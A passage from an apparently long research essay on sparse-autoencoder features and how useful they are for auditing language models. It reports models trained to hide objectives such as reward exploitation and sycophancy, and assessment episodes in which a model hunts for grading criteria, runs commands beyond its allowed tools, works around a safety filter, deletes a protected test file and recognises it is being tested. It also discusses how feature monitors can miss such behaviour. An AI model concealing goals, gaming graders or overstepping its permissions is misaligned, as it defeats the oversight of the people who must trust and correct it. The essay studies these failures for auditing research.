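An auditor also has to choose how many features the SAE should have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs of different sizes approach a unique, complete list of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

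If adding a feature from a larger SAE reduces a smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing something, but if the error increases, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added feature duplicates it. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in an SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. In the larger SAE, 657 features had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

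The common threshold of 0.7 comes from this experiment. In GPT-2, features below it tended to reduce the error when added, and features above it tended to increase it. Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 for their SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so 0.7 is a rule of thumb for GPT-2, not a general test of whether two features are the same.

Larger SAEs can combine existing features as well as add missing ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. An SAE with nine features can give each combination its own feature, so that only one is active. The second code is sparser, although the network may have no separate representation of blue squares. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of equal strength, the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which is just high enough to count as a match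 for either.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a larger one. It represented each direction as a sum of about four parts, chosen from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts related to science, famous people and Germany, among others. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, leaving much of what distinguishes the larger SAE's features unexplained.

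Size also affects agreement between seeds, but not always in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536 raised the share of unstable features from 6 to 47 per cent at one layer of Pythia 160M, but reduced it from 22 to 9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2.

### Features with close neighbours

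Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would reappear in others. One of their measures was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. They expected every run to find the isolated features, whereas the axes in a crowded region could rotate from run to run. Instead, crowded features reappeared more often.

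Crowding alone ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for firing frequency. Six measures together reached 87 per cent. A predictor fitted on Pythia 70M also worked on larger Pythia models. It worked somewhat less well on GPT-2, after the measures were rescaled.

Crowding alone could produce this result. If an SAE splits a circle into eight evenly spaced directions, any direction in the plane lies within 22.5 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.92. Every feature would then have a match in every run, even if each run split the circle at different points. Lim and colleagues checked for accidental matches by comparing when the features fired. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, and the agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The second-best match in the other run had a correlation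 close to zero.

Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that a match is not just an arbitrary direction in a shared subspace. It is good evidence about the features that matched, but Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation mainly concerns those that didn't. Both can be right if crowded features are real and easy to find again, while rare spelling features lie in a region where each run settles on different axes. Lim and colleagues used small models, and because they didn't intervene on the features, they can't say whether matched features play the same role in the network's computation.

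### Plausible labels from random networks

Researchers often judge features by automatic labels. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description, which a model then uses to predict where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also applied it to SAEs trained on copies of those models that had learned nothing, because their weights had been replaced with random numbers.

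In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Much of the structure comes from the text itself. A random network still gives each occurrence of a word a similar starting vector and transforms it in a regular way, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word and a language model can label the feature correctly. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

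The features did differ in how many tokens they covered. In trained networks, a feature's activity was spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected of more abstract features, while in random networks it mostly stayed on one or a few. A high average label score therefore shows that the features have describable triggers, but not that the network learned anything. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in small models, which fits an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues in a one-layer network.

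Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that agreement between seeds distinguished it from the trained model. The share of stable features was much lower in the random model over a wide range of cosine thresholds, although many of its features still received good labels. Like running a vision model on noise instead of photographs, this control shows what the method produces when the structure of interest is absent. It requires one more set of training runs.

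### Fake copies as a test of relevance

An auditor with a particular behaviour in mind faces another source of false findings. Among thousands of features, some will correlate with any property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled for this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each feature a fake copy. The copies have the same correlations with the other features as the originals do, but contain no extra information about the property. A classifier receives both sets, and each feature's score is

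Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the weight on the original and β̃ⱼ the weight on its copy. If a feature is irrelevant, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10 per cent, the method picks the lowest threshold τ for which

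(1 + number of scores at or below −τ) / (number of scores at or above τ) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar tested which of the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia 70M distinguish positive from negative film reviews. With 4,096 reviews, the method selected 129 features. By the formula, at most 11 features had equally large negative scores.

The guarantee depends on the copies matching the originals' distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, but SAE features are often exactly zero and never negative, so the true error rate could differ from 10 per cent. The copies are also random, so a new draw could lead to a somewhat different set of selected features.

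Knockoffs test whether features in one SAE are related to one task, not whether another seed would find them, so the test can't fully support the word "real" in the title. A selected feature might be missing from the next SAE. Enkhbayar describes the other 75 per cent of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature for commas could appear in every run and still have nothing to do with sentiment.

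### Are groups more stable?

A method that learns whole subspaces doesn't have to choose axes within them, so rotated axes should not affect it, but it still has to decide which dimensions belong together. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs with different seeds on the same artificial shapes. Most groups from one run could be clearly matched with groups from another by when they were active. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori were each recovered well by a single group in nearly every run. Other shapes were recovered well by one group in some runs but split among several in others. Every shape was captured by a single group in at least one run.

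The splits formed early in training. Two groups began to specialise in the same shape and at first became more alike. Each then learned mainly from the inputs on which it was active, which reinforced the differences between them until they hardly overlapped. When each input contained four shapes, allowing eight active groups instead of four made the splitting worse, and no group captured a whole shape by itself.

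Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by turning off the weaker of two groups for an input when both are strongly active and their directions overlap. A group that is repeatedly the weaker one is eventually excluded for good. This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent on their hardest data. Because the rule relies on overlap between subspaces, it might also suppress one of two real features that share dimensions.

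When groups are smaller than a feature, the way they divide it can be as arbitrary as the choice of axes within a group. In artificial data with a known 16-dimensional feature, Dalili and Mahdavi needed an average of 1.2 groups to capture it when groups had 16 dimensions and 2.1 when they had eight. These averages are close to the minimums of one and two, so the method found the subspace with both group sizes. But if the feature fills its 16 dimensions evenly, it can be divided into two groups of eight in endless ways that fit the data equally well. Two runs could then find the same feature but have no group in common. Matching groups one to one would miss that the feature is the same, just as matching single directions does in a plane, so the comparison has to allow several groups in one run to correspond to one or more in another.

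These tests used artificial data, where the right subspaces are known. On real networks, Jerpelea and Ananthram instead compared BSFs trained on DINOv3 or CLIP alone with one trained on both. The joint version contained counterparts for 82 per cent of the DINOv3 groups but only 53 per cent of the CLIP groups. They couldn't tell whether CLIP's features are harder to recover or are mostly a subset of DINOv3's. Repeating the single-network runs with new seeds would show how much of CLIP's 47 per cent shortfall comes from ordinary variation between runs.

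## What have learned features contributed to audits?

Features are worth an auditor's time if they help reveal something that the model's ordinary answers would not. The most direct test is to hide a behaviour in a model and see which tools help investigators find it.

### Planted behaviours

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, trained it to conceal this objective, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

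Three out of four is a good result for auditing, but it doesn't show how much SAEs contributed, because there were other ways to find the answer. One, which needs no access to activations, is to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal knowledge that the model has learned to hide when answering as the assistant. Marks later wrote in an online discussion of SAEs that semantic search (searching text by meaning) was also a good baseline in the game. Marks took this mainly as a sign that training data is easier to understand with ordinary methods than the researchers had realised.

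The same teams can't replay the game with a different SAE because they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the people with an AI agent. They trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. Each copy learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the copies not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 target models.

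The agent could chat with a target and use one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs. The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the target and listed the 50 most active features at each token, leaving out tokens where the features had no common theme.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's internals. A second language model wrote many varied openings, and the tool gave them to the target as raw text to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

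They did help in one case, a model that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a language model trained to describe activations in words) | 14 |
| Writing the first words of the target's answer, with varied prompts | 15 |
| Raw text to continue, with varied openings | 15 |

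The active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. I would be surprised if that were luck, but the case is weaker than it looks.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose this target from 56 as an illustration, and it was one of the 12 they had used to tune their tools. A useless tool would produce a gain this large in fewer than 1 per cent of comparisons, but one such gain among 56 targets would not be very surprising. Three other tools did better on the same model.

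In another case, the agent didn't use a relevant feature. The target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The benchmark therefore measures the SAE and the agent together, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same list.

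Repeating each audit 16 times varied the agent's choices but not the dictionary. Every run used the same public SAE on the same layer, and that SAE came from the original Llama, not the altered copies. If the extra training created a new direction, the SAE might have no feature for it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) uses no dictionary. It subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeps only the strongest direction of the difference. This isolates the planted behaviour because the change is so concentrated. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours that arise more diffusely in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones.

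### Features in developers' assessments

A developer examining a new model has no planted answer to check against. Anthropic tried SAE features as a practical tool in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and used them on a larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview in April. For Mythos Preview, its researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They listed concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find the matching features.

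They then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which one of these features reached the top 1 per cent of a comparison set. Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active while the model found a way to run commands outside the tools it had been given.

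Anthropic offers these as case studies, which don't show how many bad episodes the features missed or how many a reader of the transcripts would have caught without them. Sometimes the transcript alone was enough to show the problem. In one episode, the model came across the answer to its task by accident, used it, and wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active at that point, but they only confirmed what the model had written.

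A different episode is better evidence for the features. A safety filter had blocked a dangerous setting in a script, and the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active although the text mentioned none of them. But descriptions from a second tool, an activation verbalizer (Anthropic's version of the activation oracle), suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention of a check rather than a judgement that circumvention was wrong.

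The two tools disagreed more sharply about a model that deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of tokens. The SAE had an active feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small. That is plausible, since Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs contain features missing from smaller ones. But verbalizers can invent details, and the task's instructions mentioned a reward, so the references to a grader could have come from there. A larger SAE would have been a useful check. Anthropic also didn't test whether the apparent awareness affected what the model did.

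In the episode with the accidental answer, Anthropic inferred that the model's first, overly broad search was an honest mistake, partly because no worrying features were active when the model wrote it. But an SAE that lacks a feature for graders could lack others too, so finding no worrying features active is weak evidence that the mistake was honest.

Anthropic tested some features by changing their strength. In a transcript where the model was searching for login credentials, weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model do the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase encouraged the bad action and a larger one suppressed it. An auditor who logged only the feature's strength could not tell from a high value whether the model was about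 to take the bad action or avoid it. Similarly, a steady group norm does not show how later layers use the position.

Features were less helpful in explaining where the behaviour came from. The effect of a single feature often changed during training, so Anthropic found it hard to attribute changes in behaviour to particular features. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands worked better, an approach similar to the semantic search in the auditing game.

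By June, the summary of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* assessment stated that Claude Mythos 5 is aware, while taking reckless actions, that they are transgressive. Good labels alone don't show that features can support a claim like that, since Heap and colleagues got good labels even from networks with random weights. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic cross-checked its features with verbalizers and interventions, which is much better than relying on labels, but its account of these cases includes no comparison with a second SAE or another seed.

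### Simple probes do better at a known task

If an auditor already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a linear probe is the obvious alternative. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights chosen to separate the examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared how well probes and SAEs detected harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and held out some jailbreaks and datasets for the final test.

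The linear probe was almost perfect on this final test. The probability that it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one was above 0.99, even on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. Classifiers with up to 50 features came much closer, but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

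This is the only case in which researchers properly checked whether a different dictionary would change the conclusion. Smith and colleagues retrained SAEs from scratch on conversations, fine-tuned existing ones and reset some of their features. The variants that used conversations did about equally well, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the activation itself, so the SAE had discarded relevant information that regrouping the same directions would not recover.

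SAEs helped find mistakes in the data. One of the best features for telling harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on many more datasets. They point out that earlier successes with SAEs each came from a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. SAEs beat other methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods could also find the accidental patterns in datasets. In their blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call the results "substantially more negative" than those they had published a few months earlier, but leave open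 that some future form of SAE could be useful.

Marks argued that such comparisons are not a fair test of SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into meaningful features might not generalise better than a linear probe, because a good classifier might need more than a few of those features. In a fairer test, a person would use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Marks had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Removing the gender features improved the classifier without any labelled examples of gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

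Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers, replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, because they should at least have come close if they had found the right concepts. Another participant objected that "harmful" was the researchers' concept and perhaps not the network's. If the network uses a slightly different concept that agrees with the human labels 98 per cent of the time, a probe trained on the labels will find the human concept, while an SAE might correctly find the network's and score worse. Predicting what the model does next, such as whether it refuses, would be a better test of whether the SAE has found what the network uses.

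That objection is strongest for audits in which nobody knows the concept in advance. It is much weaker when an auditor wants to detect harmful requests and has thousands of labelled examples, because a probe then works better and takes fewer resources.

### No audit with grouped features yet

None of these audits used grouped features. The SAEs in AuditBench and in Anthropic's assessment assign one direction to each feature, as did the SAEs that performed worse than probes. Researchers have changed model outputs by altering groups of features that represent months of the year or pretzels, but they were not looking for hidden behaviour.

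Whether an auditor monitors single directions or groups of them could affect what the auditor sees. Suppose a concept fills a plane, an SAE has two perpendicular directions in that plane, and the auditor flags any transcript where either direction exceeds 2.5. A strength of 3 along either direction is flagged, but the same strength halfway between them gives only 2.12 on each, so the transcript passes. A threshold on the group norm would catch both cases. It is unknown whether concepts such as deception are arranged this way. If they aren't, a group could just as easily raise false alarms by merging unrelated features.

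Smith and colleagues found a way to remove SAE features that are active very often and are hard to interpret. In the replies, a commenter asked how they knew that these were not the axes of common features with several dimensions. If they were, splitting them up would take the SAE further from the network's own features. One of the researchers agreed that something like this was quite plausible, but they had not tested it.

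AuditBench would be a natural place to start because its models and agent are public. Researchers could replace the SAE with a BSF trained on the same layer and keep everything else the same.

### The auditor and the physiologist

An auditor is better off than a physiologist in most practical respects. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cell at a time, and Rust and colleagues needed long recordings to find a cell's weaker filters. An auditor can record every unit in a network, without noise, as often as they like. They can also rerun the network from the same point, which a physiologist can't do with a cat's brain. To study destructive actions, Anthropic cut transcripts off just before the action and let the model continue many times, with and without changes to its activations.

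Auditors can also test their methods on models that have been given known behaviours, and AuditBench has 56 such models. Neuroscientists cannot run the equivalent test on visual cortex, because they cannot install a new kind of receptive field in a monkey.

Unlike an anaesthetised cat, a language model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested in 7.6 per cent of its turns during automated audits, either in its text or in the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations. In most of these turns, the awareness appeared only in the verbalizer's descriptions. When researchers suppressed directions related to being tested or observed, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. The researchers derived these directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, not from an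 SAE.

Evaluation awareness has since become a bigger problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 received a high score for it, meaning that a judge model connected internal signs of test awareness with a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes behaviour. We can't determine that from the judge's scores without an intervention.

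Physiologists can check whether a cell is selective for orientation and tolerant of phase by showing it gratings and varying one property at a time. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent stimuli for a model's goals or knowledge. Pairs of contrasting prompts come closest, but each pair gives only two points, and someone has to think of the concept first.

A useful deception feature must respond when the model deceives someone, whatever the subject, but not when the model merely reads about deception or writes a story with a liar in it. Anthropic had to remove flagged transcripts of these harmless kinds, so its features were not selective enough on their own. A physiologist would vary the stimulus and map where the response starts and stops, but nobody yet knows which properties to vary for deception.
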